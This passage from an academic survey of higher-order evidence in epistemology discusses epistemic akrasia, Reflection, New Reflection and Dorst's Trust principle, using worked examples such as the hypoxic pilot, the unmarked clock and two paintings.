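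A mathematical result that Dorst mentions somewhat supports the conjecture. In most finite frames, if we take the expectation of a quantity, then the expectation of that expectation, and so on, the values approach the same number in every world. The pilot's evidence supports a credence of 0.7 or 0.6, depending on the world. The expectation of that credence is 0.675 or 0.65, the next expectation is about 0.669 or 0.663, and the values approach 2/3. But this does not show that her evidence supports a credence of 2/3. An internalist would still need a reason for her to adopt 2/3 instead of the initial 0.7.

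Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, questions whether hypoxia examples involve higher-order uncertainty. Her pilot is 0.5 confident of having enough fuel to reach Los Angeles, reads the dials and becomes much more confident. She then learns that pilots in her condition judge such readings no better than chance. If the right response is to return to 0.5, and she knows this, she may be certain what her total evidence supports and unsure only what the dials support. Dorst's pilot hears a warning that doesn't point to an exact figure, so it is more plausible that she is unsure what her total evidence supports.

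Schoenfield also argues that we cannot treat our judgements about what evidence supports like thermometer readings. If a thermometer turns out to be useless, we go back to the credence we had before we read it. For the pilot to return to 0.5 in the same way, she must have started out 0.5 confident that the dials supported having enough fuel. But someone that unsure what the dials support should have only 0.5 credence that she has enough fuel when she reads them. Then the dials do not strongly support having enough fuel, and she was wrong to judge that they did. Schoenfield therefore sketches an account on which the pilot's immediate opinions defer to those she would reach by careful reflection. The warning makes the pilot doubt that her reflection on the plane is reliable, so her uncertainty is not about what is rational. This describes her change of mind well, but it does not explain away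 the juror's uncertainty about who was irrational.

### Evidence about evidence

If people are often unsure what their evidence supports, almost anything they learn can bear on the question. *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* (Hedden and Dorst 2021) begins with the example of wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office. The shavings may strongly support the claim that he carves wood there, or he may have brought them in on his boots. Learning that they strongly support the claim would make it more probable that he carves there. If one claim makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable. So learning that Roger carves wood in his office is evidence that the shavings strongly supported this claim. In the same way, learning that a coin landed heads is evidence that it was biased towards heads.

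The pilot's frame gives the same result. If she learned that the altitude was safe, the probability that her earlier evidence supported 0.7 would rise from 0.75 to 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86.

The general argument assumes that people should typically be unsure exactly how strongly their evidence supports a claim, and that the claim is typically more likely to be true if their evidence supports it more strongly. Hedden and Dorst conclude that we cannot sort evidence into separate first-order and higher-order kinds. Even the claim that Roger carves wood in his office is both, since it entails itself and also bears on how strongly the shavings supported it. Some philosophers think that the ordinary rules of probability fail for higher-order evidence. If the term is used this broadly, the rules would fail almost everywhere, which is hard to believe. To defend their view, these philosophers would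 need a narrower definition that covers the hypoxic pilot but not the wood shavings.

### What one has learned and what it supports

The viewer of the clock is unsure what she has learned, while the student with the maths problem is unsure what her evidence supports. Frames with a single prior can model only the viewer's kind of uncertainty, but the pilot's frame models the student's. In every world, the pilot's evidence leaves open the same four worlds, so the frame satisfies both positive and negative access. Even a successful defence of those principles would therefore leave the pilot unsure which credence to have.

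Dorst also applies his frames to uncertainty about logic. If someone is unsure whether an argument is valid, we can add worlds where it is valid and worlds where it isn't. The mathematics works, but it is hard to say what the extra worlds represent, since a valid argument could not have been invalid.

An internalist may answer that a perfect reasoner would have no such doubts. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even ideal rationality does not require certainty about logic, because this requirement can conflict with the requirement to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence. Hedden and Dorst add that unlimited memory and computing speed would not be enough for anyone to know exactly how to weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.

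Failures of KK and improbable knowing arise only for a person who cannot tell what she has learned, as does the problem of how she should update. Dorst's proof that Trust holds exactly when free evidence is always worth having also applies only to frames with a single prior. In other frames, Trust still holds whenever free evidence is always worth having, but it can hold even when free evidence is not always worth having.

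By contrast, any higher-order uncertainty causes trouble for Reflection and for the ban on epistemic akrasia. The pilot is certain of what she has learned, and her evidence supports a credence of 0.7. But on that same evidence, the expected value of the credence it supports is only 0.675.

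## Epistemic akrasia and whether it can be rational

Someone who judges that she ought to stop drinking but pours another glass shows akrasia, or weakness of will. Someone shows epistemic akrasia when she holds an opinion that conflicts with her own view of which opinion her evidence supports. For example, she might believe "it will rain, but my evidence doesn't support that". The enkratic requirement forbids such combinations, and many philosophers treat this requirement as obvious.

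Akrasia is harder to define for credences, because a person may have no single view about what her evidence supports. Suppose she is 0.5 confident of rain. She thinks it 35% likely that her evidence supports 0.4, 30% likely that it supports 0.5 and 35% likely that it supports 0.6. She doesn't seem akratic, because her doubts balance. Dorst compares them to weights on a bar, each placed at a credence her evidence might support and as heavy as that possibility is probable. The bar balances at the weighted average, which is her expectation of the supported credence. On this definition, a person is akratic if her credence differs from that expectation.

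The hypoxic pilot's evidence supports a credence of 0.7, but her expectation of the supported credence, given that evidence, is 0.675. If she follows her evidence, she will therefore be slightly akratic, because she will think that her credence is certainly not too low and may be too high. That is much less jarring than "it will rain, but my evidence doesn't support that", so the definition of akrasia covers more than the remarks that made the requirement to avoid it look obvious.

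### Why akrasia looks irrational

Sophie Horowitz argued in 2014 that ordinary cases of akrasia are irrational. In her main example, a detective called Sam is working late at night on a jewel theft. He knows that his evidence strongly supports the guilt of one of many suspects, and he correctly works out that it supports Lucy's. His partner then tells him that nine of his last ten pieces of late-night reasoning were sloppy, so his evidence probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt. Sam rationally trusts his partner.

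Suppose Sam still believes that Lucy did it, but now also believes that his evidence supports her innocence. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) reports Horowitz's view that Sam could then infer that his evidence about Lucy is misleading, and that he was lucky to reach the truth in spite of it. But Horowitz thinks he isn't entitled to dismiss this evidence, because he has nothing else to go on.

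He could also reason his way out of the warning. If he kept his conclusions on ten sleepy nights in a row, he could count ten correct answers and infer that he reasons very well when tired. Horowitz finds this absurd, since the only evidence for his success would be the conclusions that the warning called into question. Strangely, he should also bet heavily on Lucy's guilt while thinking that anyone who read the file properly would take the other side of the bet.

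Hawthorne and colleagues answer that akrasia is often harmless. They describe someone who is 79% confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series, and knows that this is the right credence. She thinks a credence of 75% is enough for belief, but the real threshold is 80%. So she thinks she ought to believe that the Yankees will get there, but she doesn't believe it. Her only mistake is about the threshold. They also imagine someone who reasonably trusts an epistemologist's false claim that nobody knows anything and so no belief is rational. It would be harsh to call her irrational for continuing to believe that it is raining.

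These examples count against an enkratic requirement without exceptions, but they do little to help Sam, who has no odd theory about belief or rationality. Hawthorne and colleagues say the verdict on his case depends on the details. Suppose he remembers an alibi for each of the nine other suspects, and his partner tells him that he mixes up alibis half the time. He might still know all nine alibis, although it is now improbable on his evidence that he does.

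### The exception for clocks and dartboards

Horowitz accepts that akrasia can be rational in cases like the unmarked clock. Take the dial with 60 positions and a margin for error of one step, and let the hand point to position *w*. Now consider the claim that the hand is one step from *w*:

| Where the hand is | What the viewer's evidence leaves open | Is the hand one step from *w*? | Credence in this claim that her evidence supports |
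|---|---|---|---|
| *w* − 1 | *w* − 2, *w* − 1, *w* | yes | 1/3 |
| *w* | *w* − 1, *w*, *w* + 1 | no | 2/3 |
| *w* + 1 | *w*, *w* + 1, *w* + 2 | yes | 1/3 |

When the hand is at *w*, her evidence supports a credence of 2/3 in the claim. But at two of the three positions she leaves open, her evidence would support a credence of only 1/3. So there is a 2/3 probability, given her evidence, that it supports only 1/3, and her expectation of the supported credence is (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9. If she follows her evidence, she will think that the claim is probably true and that her evidence probably makes it improbable.

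In Horowitz's example, a dart can land only on the points of a grid, and an observer may mistake its position for any of the four neighbouring points. When the dart lands in the middle of such a group, her evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that it hit one of those four neighbours. It is also 0.8 probable on her evidence that her evidence supports only a 0.2 credence in that claim. This combination is less strange than it sounds, because among the positions she can't rule out, her evidence supports high confidence in the claim where it is false and low confidence where it is true. Horowitz calls such evidence "falsity-guiding". A detective's evidence usually supports the guilt of the person who did it, so Sam can't excuse his akrasia in this way.

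Hawthorne and colleagues reply that this exception is too narrow. In one of their examples, the margin is two steps and the hand is at 10, so the viewer leaves open the positions from 8 to 12. They consider the claim that the hand is at 8, 10, 12 or 14.

| Where the hand is | Is the claim true? | Credence that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 2/5 |
| 9 | no | 2/5 |
| 10 | yes | 3/5 |
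| 11 | no | 2/5 |
| 12 | yes | 3/5 |

With the hand at 10, the viewer's evidence supports the claim to degree 3/5, but the probability that it supports the claim to a degree below 1/2 is also 3/5. So she is akratic, although the evidence favours the truth at every one of the five positions except 8. Horowitz has therefore not found what all the acceptable cases have in common. Still, position 8 has a probability of only 1/5, so the viewer has no reason to dismiss her evidence as misleading, and her akrasia is milder than Sam's.

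Hawthorne and colleagues also give an example in which the person *knows* the claim. Someone floating in space can't distinguish her location from any other point within a distance of 1, so she knows only that she is inside a particular sphere of radius 1. About 66% of the sphere's volume is more than 0.7 from its centre. If she were anywhere in that outer region, her evidence would make it less than 50% likely that she was inside the original sphere. So she is certain that she is inside the sphere, but it is about 66% probable, given her evidence, that her evidence makes this improbable.

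### Larger gaps from failures of negative access

Positive access fails in the clock case as described, so someone who accepts positive access can reject the description. They can't give the same reply to the red wall case, where only negative access fails. When the wall is white, the evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that it is red, but also makes it 0.9 probable that the evidence supports certainty that it is red. The expected value of the supported credence is therefore (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.99. Salow notes that the choice of 0.9 does not matter. If the red appearance supports the claim to degree *x*, the expected value is 2*x* − *x*², which equals *x* only when *x* is 0 or 1.

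A gap of 0.09 may seem too small to matter, but Salow constructs cases with gaps as large as one likes. Imagine a creature with 100 independent senses that could be in any of 111 equally probable situations:

- In ten of them, every sense works.
- In 100 of them, exactly one sense is fooled, and it is a different sense each time.
- In the last one, every sense is fooled.

A sense that works rules out every situation in which it would be fooled. If every sense is fooled, the creature can't rule out anything, so its credence that all its senses work should be 10/111, or about 0.09. In each of the other 110 situations, its evidence would support a credence of at least 10/11, or about 0.91, so it should also be over 0.99 confident that its evidence supports a credence at least that high. Positive access holds in every situation.

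### Samet's result

A person with higher-order uncertainty cannot, in general, avoid akrasia by choosing a credence that balances her doubts. Dov Samet proved this, and Dorst gives a simpler proof. Suppose that in every world of a frame, and for every claim, the supported credence equals the expectation of the supported credence. Then in every world, one should be certain that one should have no higher-order uncertainty.

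Dorst illustrates the problem with two people, you and Selena, who share their evidence. Exactly one of you is rational. Selena is 0.9 confident that she is the rational one, and you are 0.5 confident that she is. So the evidence supports 0.9 if Selena is rational and 0.5 if you are. If you are the rational one, the evidence supports your credence of 0.5, but your expectation of the supported credence is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7.

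Moving to 0.7 would not fix this, because you would then think it more likely that the evidence supports 0.9, and your expectation would rise to 0.78. Your credence equals your expectation only at 5/6, or about 0.83. But at 5/6 you would be certain that your credence was wrong, since you know that the evidence supports either 0.9 or 0.5.

The general proof first shows that a frame which satisfies the requirement must divide the worlds anyone leaves open into separate groups, where a person at any world in a group leaves open exactly the worlds in that group. Suppose that the evidence supports different credences in some claim at different worlds in a group, and consider a world where the supported credence is highest. The expectation there is an average of that highest value and at least one lower value, so it is below the highest value and the requirement fails. The evidence must therefore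 support the same credences throughout the group, so a person at any world in it cannot be uncertain about which credences the evidence supports.

The result shows that the requirement conflicts with rational higher-order uncertainty, but it doesn't settle which of the two to give up. Dorst gives up the requirement, because a juror who disagrees with an equally able colleague should be unsure which of them was irrational. Skipper argues that because akrasia is irrational, we have reason to think that rational people are always certain what their total evidence supports. The jury example seems stronger to me than an intuition about gaps as small as the pilot's.

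### Four ways to respond

In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz describe an anaesthetist, Anton, who works out from a patient's notes that dose B is right, which the notes strongly support. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast, and says that doctors in this state prescribe the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless, but Anton has no reason to suspect that.

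Level-splitting is the view that evidence can support a claim and also support thinking that it does not support that claim. Williamson, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates and Weatherson have defended versions of it. On this view, Anton should be highly confident that B is right but only 0.6 confident that his evidence supports B. His opinion about B rests on the notes, which are about the patient, while his opinion about his evidence rests on the confession, which is about him.

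Horowitz summarises a further argument of Lasonen-Aarnio's. Suppose Anton should believe what the notes support unless he has reason to doubt his reasoning. He could then also have reason to doubt whether he had applied this amended rule correctly, and we would have to amend it again. To avoid amending it forever, we need some rule that holds however much he doubts himself. But if one rule can hold regardless of his doubts, it is unclear why the original rule, that he should believe what the notes support, could not.

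The drawback is that Anton may inject dose B with full confidence just after learning that he has probably been drugged. One can accept akrasia in the clock case without accepting this verdict, because medical notes are not falsity-guiding about doses.

Michael Titelbaum and Smithies take the opposite view, that a rational person makes no mistakes about what rationality requires. Titelbaum argues from the enkratic requirement, which implies that akrasia is irrational. Suppose Anton's evidence required him to believe that B is right and also made it rational to think that this belief was forbidden. He could then follow his evidence only by being akratic, so no evidence can do both. On this view, Anton may keep his confidence in B and conclude that he must be immune to the mushrooms, which looks dogmatic.

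Titelbaum still allows a rational person to be unsure which situation she is in. That uncertainty is enough to make the viewer of the clock akratic, so Titelbaum's view does not fully protect the requirement against akrasia. Smithies's view does, because he holds that an ideally rational person also knows which requirements apply to her.

A third response is that Anton faces conflicting norms. Alex Worsnip defends this view, and David Christensen once suggested it. Anton's evidence supports an akratic combination, but coherence forbids it, so he will violate one norm or the other. This explains why every answer seems wrong but leaves open which dose he should give. Worsnip thinks akratic people cannot make sense of themselves, since they think their beliefs go against their evidence. Hawthorne and colleagues point out that this applies only to people who know what they believe.

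Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, now argues that akrasia can be rational and that typical cases are irrational for reasons other than the akrasia itself. His example is Armod, a philosophy student who lowers his credence in a claim from 0.95 to 0.75 when he learns that experts disagree about it. Older students then persuade him that rational people ignore such disagreement. He now thinks 0.75 is irrational, but he keeps it, and Christensen thinks he is right to.

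Christensen shows that defending Armod on the grounds that he expects 0.75 to be more accurate than 0.95 does not always work. Suppose the students also persuade Armod to measure inaccuracy by the distance between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Given his credence of 0.75, the expected distance is 0.375 for 0.75 and 0.275 for 0.95. But 0.75 still seems to be the right response to the disagreement.

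Christensen's explanation is simpler. The warning about Sam's late-night reasoning is evidence that such reasoning leads him to false conclusions, so he should become less confident of Lucy's guilt even if he has never thought about rationality. The students' theory gives Armod no comparable reason to change his mind. Christensen can therefore explain what is wrong with Sam without a general ban on akrasia. His explanation also fits the clock case, where the viewer's doubts about what her evidence supports are not evidence that she has reasoned badly.

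The fourth response, Dorst's, allows only mild akrasia. He wants to exclude cases like that of Sybil and Phan, who are each 0.9 confident that the other is the rational one. If Sybil is in fact rational, the evidence supports 0.9 confidence in the conjunction "Phan is rational, but the evidence supports 0.9 confidence that he is not". Dorst excludes this case with a rule called Trust, on which one should be at least *t* confident of a claim given that the evidence supports it to at least degree *t*. Trust allows the gaps in the examples of Selena and the red wall, but not those in the examples of the creature with 100 senses and the one-step clock. Anyone who accepts Trust must therefore reject the usual description of the clock.

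Skipper worries that allowing mild akrasia while forbidding the blatant kind is ad hoc, though he grants that Dorst may have a principled way to separate them. Trust distinguishes the two precisely, but whether the distinction is principled depends on whether there is a reason to accept Trust other than what it implies about akrasia.

### Salow's elusive externalism

Salow tries to show that akrasia is irrational even though negative access fails and following one's evidence is enough for rationality. He first compares akrasia to a case in which someone has strong evidence that it is raining but doesn't believe it. Her evidence then supports "it is raining and I don't believe that it is". But if she came to believe this, she would have evidence that the second half was false. So a person's evidence can support a state that she can't be in while conforming to her evidence.

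Salow argues that the red wall is similar, except that what changes is the standard for counting something as evidence:

1. A woman looks at a white wall under a red lamp and ignores the possibility of misleading light. She is certain that the wall is red. By her relaxed standard, simply looking at a red wall in ordinary light would make "the wall is red" part of her evidence.
2. By that standard, her actual evidence supports a credence of 0.9, with an expectation of 0.99. So akratic evidence exists. But she is not akratic, because she is certain both that the wall is red and that her evidence establishes it. She is simply more confident than her evidence warrants.
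3. To conform to her evidence, she would have to lower her credence to 0.9 and take the lamp seriously. This would raise her standard, so that "the wall is red" could be part of her evidence only if she had checked the lighting.
4. She knows that she has not checked it. By the stricter standard, her evidence supports 0.9 whether the wall is red or white. Her expectation is therefore also 0.9, and she is still not akratic.

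This looks like a verbal trick, since she still expects her evidence by the old standard to support 0.99. Salow replies that she no longer tries to conform her beliefs to that standard, so she is no more akratic than someone who breaks a rule she doesn't endorse. The reply is fair if doubt changes which facts she should rely on. Someone who thinks the standard stays the same will say she is still akratic.

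The view also implies that a coherent person can never suspect that she is currently violating negative access, because taking the possibility seriously would raise her standard and remove the violation. Salow has to avoid implying that she can't suspect other people of violating it either. If I have secretly taken a friend's lunch from the fridge, I can obviously think that he doesn't know it is there and doesn't know that he doesn't know. Salow therefore suggests that only one's own possible errors raise the standard.

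Even so, it is odd that someone who remembers violating negative access yesterday must be certain that she is not violating it now. Salow compares this to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but also knows that books like hers always contain mistakes. The comparison shows that other views face a similar puzzle, but it does not solve either puzzle.

Salow limits his solution to failures of negative access and sees no obvious way to extend it. On the one-step clock, the viewer already takes seriously both neighbouring positions that make her akratic. If this raised her standard so that she could no longer rule out *their* neighbours, the same reasoning would seem to continue around the dial until she had learned nothing by looking. Salow also proves that a coherent person who is certain that she satisfies negative access is never akratic, but he assumes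 that she knows her evidence satisfies positive access and knows exactly what any body of evidence supports. The proof does not apply to the hypoxic pilot, because she does not know exactly what any body of evidence supports.

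## How one's credence should answer to what one's evidence may support

Someone who is unsure what her evidence supports still needs some way to follow it. Samet's result shows that people with this higher-order uncertainty cannot always match their credence to the one they expect their evidence to support. Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule about conditional credences, specifically how confident someone should be of a claim *given* that her evidence supports it to a certain degree.

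### Reflection

The obvious answer is Reflection, the principle that one's credence in a claim, given that one's evidence supports it to degree *t*, should be *t*. In symbols, P(*p* | P(*p*) = *t*) = *t*, where P again stands for whatever credences a person's evidence supports. Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule in 1984 for deferring to one's own future opinions.

Dorst gives a simple counterexample to Reflection. You and Imani have the same evidence, and exactly one of you has responded to it rationally. Imani is certain that she is the rational one, and you are 50% confident that she is. Suppose that the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 that Imani is rational. By Reflection, your credence on this supposition should be 0.5. But Imani's credence is 1, so if the evidence supports 0.5, you are the rational one, and your credence on this supposition that she is rational should be 0.

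Reflection fails here because learning what your evidence supported gives you new evidence. Your credence of 0.5 may have been perfectly rational, but you formed it without knowing that it was. This new evidence counts against Imani, because you knew that the old evidence supported either 0.5 or 1 and have now learned that it supported 0.5.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues give a general version of this argument in *Deference Done Better* (2021). If your evidence supports some doubt about whether a certain set of credences is the one it supports, Reflection requires you to keep that doubt even on the supposition that this set is the one it supports. This argument concerns a person's whole set of supported credences, whereas Reflection as stated above concerns one claim at a time. Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference* that the two versions of Reflection differ only in one peculiar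 kind of case, where the worlds form a ring and the supported credence in each world is split equally between that world and the next. Even there, the difference disappears if we add an unrelated coin toss to the description of each world, so we can safely ignore it.

Uncertainty about what one has learned also defeats Reflection. In the red wall example, the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.9 that the wall is red only when the wall is white. Given that it supports 0.9, the right credence is therefore 0. Williamson proves that this problem is general. Take any finite frame in which all evidence is true and every world has some prior probability. Reflection holds in it exactly when the evidence is transparent. He shows that Reflection requires both halves of transparency:

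- Positive access. Suppose that someone in world *w* leaves open world *x*, and that someone in *x* leaves open world *y*. In *x*, the evidence supports "I am in *y*" to some degree above 0. Someone in *w* leaves open that her evidence supports this claim to exactly that degree, and by Reflection she should then have the same credence in it. So she must leave open *y* too.
- Negative access. Suppose that someone in *x* leaves open *y*, and let *p* be the strongest claim that is part of her evidence in *y*. By positive access, the evidence makes *p* certain wherever *p* is true. If the evidence in *x* supported *p* only to some degree between 0 and 1, then *p* would be false in every world where it had exactly that support. The right credence given that degree of support would be 0, which contradicts Reflection. So *p* must be certain in *x*, and therefore true there. This means that someone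 in *y* leaves open *x*.

Anyone who accepts the description of the evidence in the red wall example therefore has to give up Reflection, even if she accepts positive access.

### New Reflection and the sycophants

In 2013 Adam Elga proposed a repair called New Reflection, which resembles earlier proposals by Ned Hall and David Lewis about deferring to objective chance. Given that the evidence supports a certain set of credences, New Reflection requires one to conditionalize those credences on that fact before adopting them, instead of adopting them as they are.

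New Reflection gives the right answer about Imani. Given that your credences are the rational ones, you should have the credences you would have if you knew this, and you would then be certain that Imani is not the rational one. The principle also allows higher-order uncertainty, but it barely limits the credences people should have before they learn what their evidence supports.

Dorst's example of two sycophants, Sybil and Phan, shows a serious problem with New Reflection. Each thinks the other is probably the rational one. They know that one of them is, and they would agree about everything if they learned which, so they satisfy New Reflection. But the evidence about who is rational is certain to point the wrong way. It supports a credence of only 0.1 that Phan is rational if she is, and 0.9 if she is not.

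Suppose someone offers Sybil and Phan a choice of two bets, which they may also decline. One wins a dollar if Phan is the rational one and loses a dollar otherwise, and the other has the opposite payoffs. They can work out that whichever bet their evidence favours will lose, yet their evidence still favours making it. They can also be certain that a credence of 0.5 would be closer to the truth than the credence their evidence supports.

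Dorst considers two defences of such cases. The first is that rationality sometimes does make people worse off, as when someone threatens to empty your bank account if your credences are rational. But that threat penalises being rational, whereas Sybil and Phan face the same options and payoffs whether they are rational or not. They lose only because their evidence leads them to choose badly. The second defence is that God could make the evidence about some claim misleading and then announce this. Dorst answers that the announcement is itself evidence. It shows that the credence people's evidence supported *beforehand* was misleading, and they can now correct for that.

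Access principles do not rule out the sycophants either. Whichever of them is rational, the evidence leaves open the same two worlds, so both positive and negative access hold. The problem is how the supported credences relate to the truth.

### Trust

Dorst's own rule, Trust, incorporates that relation. In its simplest form, it requires that one's credence in a claim, conditional on the evidence supporting the claim to *at least* degree *t*, be at least *t*. In symbols, P(*p* | P(*p*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*. The full rule also applies to the credences that a person's evidence would support if she learned something more.

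The argument for Trust starts from the idea that evidence usually supports truths more strongly than falsehoods:

1. Suppose that learning "the evidence supports *p* to at least degree *t*" should make someone less confident of *p*. Her present credence is an average of what it should be if she learned this and what it should be if she learned the opposite. So learning that the evidence supports *p* to *less* than *t* should make her more confident of *p*.
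2. She would then have to regard *p* as less likely to be true where the evidence supports it more strongly. This contradicts the idea that supported credence goes with truth. So learning that the evidence supports *p* to at least *t* should never lower her confidence in *p*.
3. Suppose that she does learn this. Her evidence already supported a credence of at least *t*, and the new information does not lower it. So her credence should still be at least *t*.

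The argument would not work for an exact degree of support, or for a range with an upper limit, because she can learn from either that the support is weaker than she expected, as Imani did.

Trust, applied to the negation of a claim, also requires your credence in the claim to be *at most* *t*, given that the evidence supports it to at most *t*. These two requirements together do not restore Reflection. Given that the evidence supports "Imani is rational" to at least 0.5, your credence should be 0.5, since you already knew that. Given that it supports the claim to at most 0.8, your credence should be 0. Both answers satisfy Trust. But given that the support is *between* 0.5 and 0.8, your credence should again be 0, which lies outside that range.

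Trust limits how far a person's credence can depart from her opinions about what her evidence supports. Suppose she should be at least *s* confident that her evidence supports a claim to at least degree *t*. By Trust, her credence in the claim, conditional on its having that much support, should be at least *t*. Her overall credence in the claim should therefore be at least *s* × *t*. For example, if she should be 0.9 confident that her evidence supports the claim to at least degree 0.9, her credence in it should be at least 0.81.

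The same calculation limits how much higher-order doubt is compatible with a given credence. Dividing the credence by the degree of support gives the highest probability she can assign to having at least that much support:

| Credence her evidence supports | Degree of support she is considering | Highest probability that her evidence supports at least that degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
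| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 5/6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5/9 |

A person with a credence near 0 or 1 therefore has less room to seriously suspect that her evidence supports a much more moderate one. If someone should be 0.4 confident that her evidence supports a credence of at least 0.6, and 0.4 confident that it supports one of at most 0.4, her credence must lie between 0.24 and 0.76.

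In the red wall example, when the wall is white, the evidence makes it 0.9 probable that the evidence supports certainty that the wall is red. Her credence that it is red should therefore be at least 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it is exactly 0.9. But when all 100 of the creature's senses are fooled, Trust requires it to have a credence of about 0.9 that they all work, while its evidence supports only 0.09.

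Trust also explains why disagreement should change people's minds. Suppose that the judge and Judy share evidence that supports either 0.7 or 0.5 confidence that the defendant is liable, and that it actually supports 0.7. By Trust, the judge should be at least 0.7 confident that the defendant is liable given that the evidence supports 0.7, and at most 0.5 confident given that it supports 0.5. If Judy is less than 0.7 confident, that makes it more likely that the evidence supports only 0.5. Since Judy's opinion has no other bearing on the case, the judge should become less confident. Without Trust, the judge could accept the rest of this description without becoming less confident.

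### What Trust requires of evidence

Despite these benefits, Trust has a drawback. It implies positive access, the principle that when one's evidence makes a claim certain, one's evidence also makes it certain that it does so. Suppose that a person's evidence makes a claim certain but leaves open that it supports the claim only to degree 0.9. Trust requires her credence in the claim, conditional on the support being at most 0.9, to be at most 0.9. But she is already certain of the claim, and learning something she had left open cannot make her less than certain, so Trust rules out evidence of this kind.

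Williamson's clock violates positive access, so it violates Trust. On the one-step clock, when the hand is at *w*, the viewer should be 2/3 confident that the hand is one step from *w*, and also 2/3 confident that her evidence supports only 1/3 confidence in that claim. Under Trust, her confidence that the hand is one step from *w* could be at most 5/9.

Dorst takes this as a reason to reject the usual description of the clock. At each of the three positions the viewer leaves open, her evidence supports the wrong answer about whether the hand is one step from *w*, just as the sycophants' evidence does about who is rational. If E=K is true, the violation is also a failure of KK. Dorst argues that philosophers cannot both explain rational credence in terms of knowledge and deny KK. He would give up the denial of KK, because he thinks there are several ways to resist the arguments from margins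 for error.

Someone who accepts Williamson's description can reverse this argument and conclude that, if people's eyesight has limits of this kind, Trust is false, however attractive it is as an ideal. Giving up E=K might not help, since Williamson doubts that any rival theory of evidence avoids failures of access. The clock is also easier to accept than the case of the sycophants, because Sybil and Phan can tell that their evidence is certain to mislead them, and can refuse to bet. The viewer's evidence guarantees that it is misleading about this claim only when the hand is exactly at *w*, and she cannot tell that it is there. Her evidence is still a good guide to most things she might want to know about the hand. So a defender of the clock can accept that supported credence usually goes with truth, but deny the argument's assumption that it must do so for *every* claim.

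Dorst proves that in a frame with a single prior where all evidence is true, Trust holds at every world exactly when the evidence satisfies positive access and is also *nested* among the worlds a person leaves open. Evidence is nested in this sense if, for any two of those worlds, the sets of worlds that her evidence would leave open in each either have no world in common or are such that one contains the other. This requirement is harder to accept than positive access.

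Nilanjan Das and Williamson object to nesting with cases like the following. Someone looks at two unrelated paintings, each of which may be genuine or fake. Each painting is like the red wall, because she can recognise a genuine one but cannot rule out that a fake is genuine. Suppose that the four possibilities are equally probable beforehand:

| Which paintings are genuine | What her evidence leaves open | Credence it supports that both are genuine |
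|---|---|---|
| Both | both | 1 |
| Only the first | both, only the first | 1/2 |
| Only the second | both, only the second | 1/2 |
| Neither | all four possibilities | 1/4 |

The sets in the second and third rows overlap, but neither contains the other, so the evidence is not nested. Suppose that both paintings are fake, so that she leaves open all four possibilities. Her evidence supports "both are genuine" to at least 1/2 only in the first three rows, and both paintings are genuine in only one of those. Her credence that both are genuine, conditional on her evidence supporting this to at least 1/2, should therefore be 1/3. Trust requires it to be at least 1/2, so Trust fails for the two paintings together, although it holds for each one separately.

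Dorst replies that this description is incoherent. Suppose that only the first painting is genuine. The viewer is then certain that *if* only one is genuine, it is the first. She leaves open that both are genuine, so in that case too the conditional must be true and she must be certain of it. By the same reasoning from the third row, when both are genuine she is certain that if only one is, it is the second. She cannot be certain of both conditionals. Dorst therefore divides "both are genuine" into three possibilities: her grip on the first painting is firmer, her grip on the second is firmer, or neither is firmer. When only the first is genuine, the only one of these she leaves open is that her grip on the first is firmer. The sets no longer overlap, and nesting holds.

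This reply depends on disputed principles about conditionals, and it has a strange consequence. When the first painting is genuine and the second is a perfect fake, her evidence has to rule out the possibility that both are genuine and she recognises them equally well. It is hard to see how looking at a fake that she can't tell from a genuine painting could give her that information. The case of the two paintings seems to me a stronger objection to Trust than the clock case, because it does not depend on margins for error, and someone who accepts KK still has to answer it.

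### Total Trust

Dorst originally conjectured that Trust was exactly strong enough to make free evidence worth having. A computer search found a counterexample, which Dorst and colleagues describe in terms of an expert, meaning anything to which a person should defer, such as her evidence, a better-informed person or the objective chances. The counterexample has three worlds, and the expert's credences depend on which of them is actual. It also involves a quantity that varies between the worlds, such as the number of dollars an investment will gain or lose. A person's estimate of this quantity is her expectation of its value.

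| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Estimate of the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the quantity | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Credences of the person deferring | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

The person in the last row satisfies Trust. She also knows that, whichever world is actual, the expert expects the investment to make money. But she expects it to lose money, so she would rather turn it down than let the expert decide.

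Trust misses this conflict because it applies only to the probabilities of claims. A claim can be treated as a quantity with two possible values, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, but the outcomes of a decision can have many values. Total Trust extends the rule to every quantity, so that a person's estimate, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, should also be at least *t*. In frames with a single prior, Trust already implies Total Trust, so it does not change the verdicts on the wall, the clock or the paintings. Total Trust matters when a person knows exactly what her evidence is but is unsure how strongly it supports a claim.

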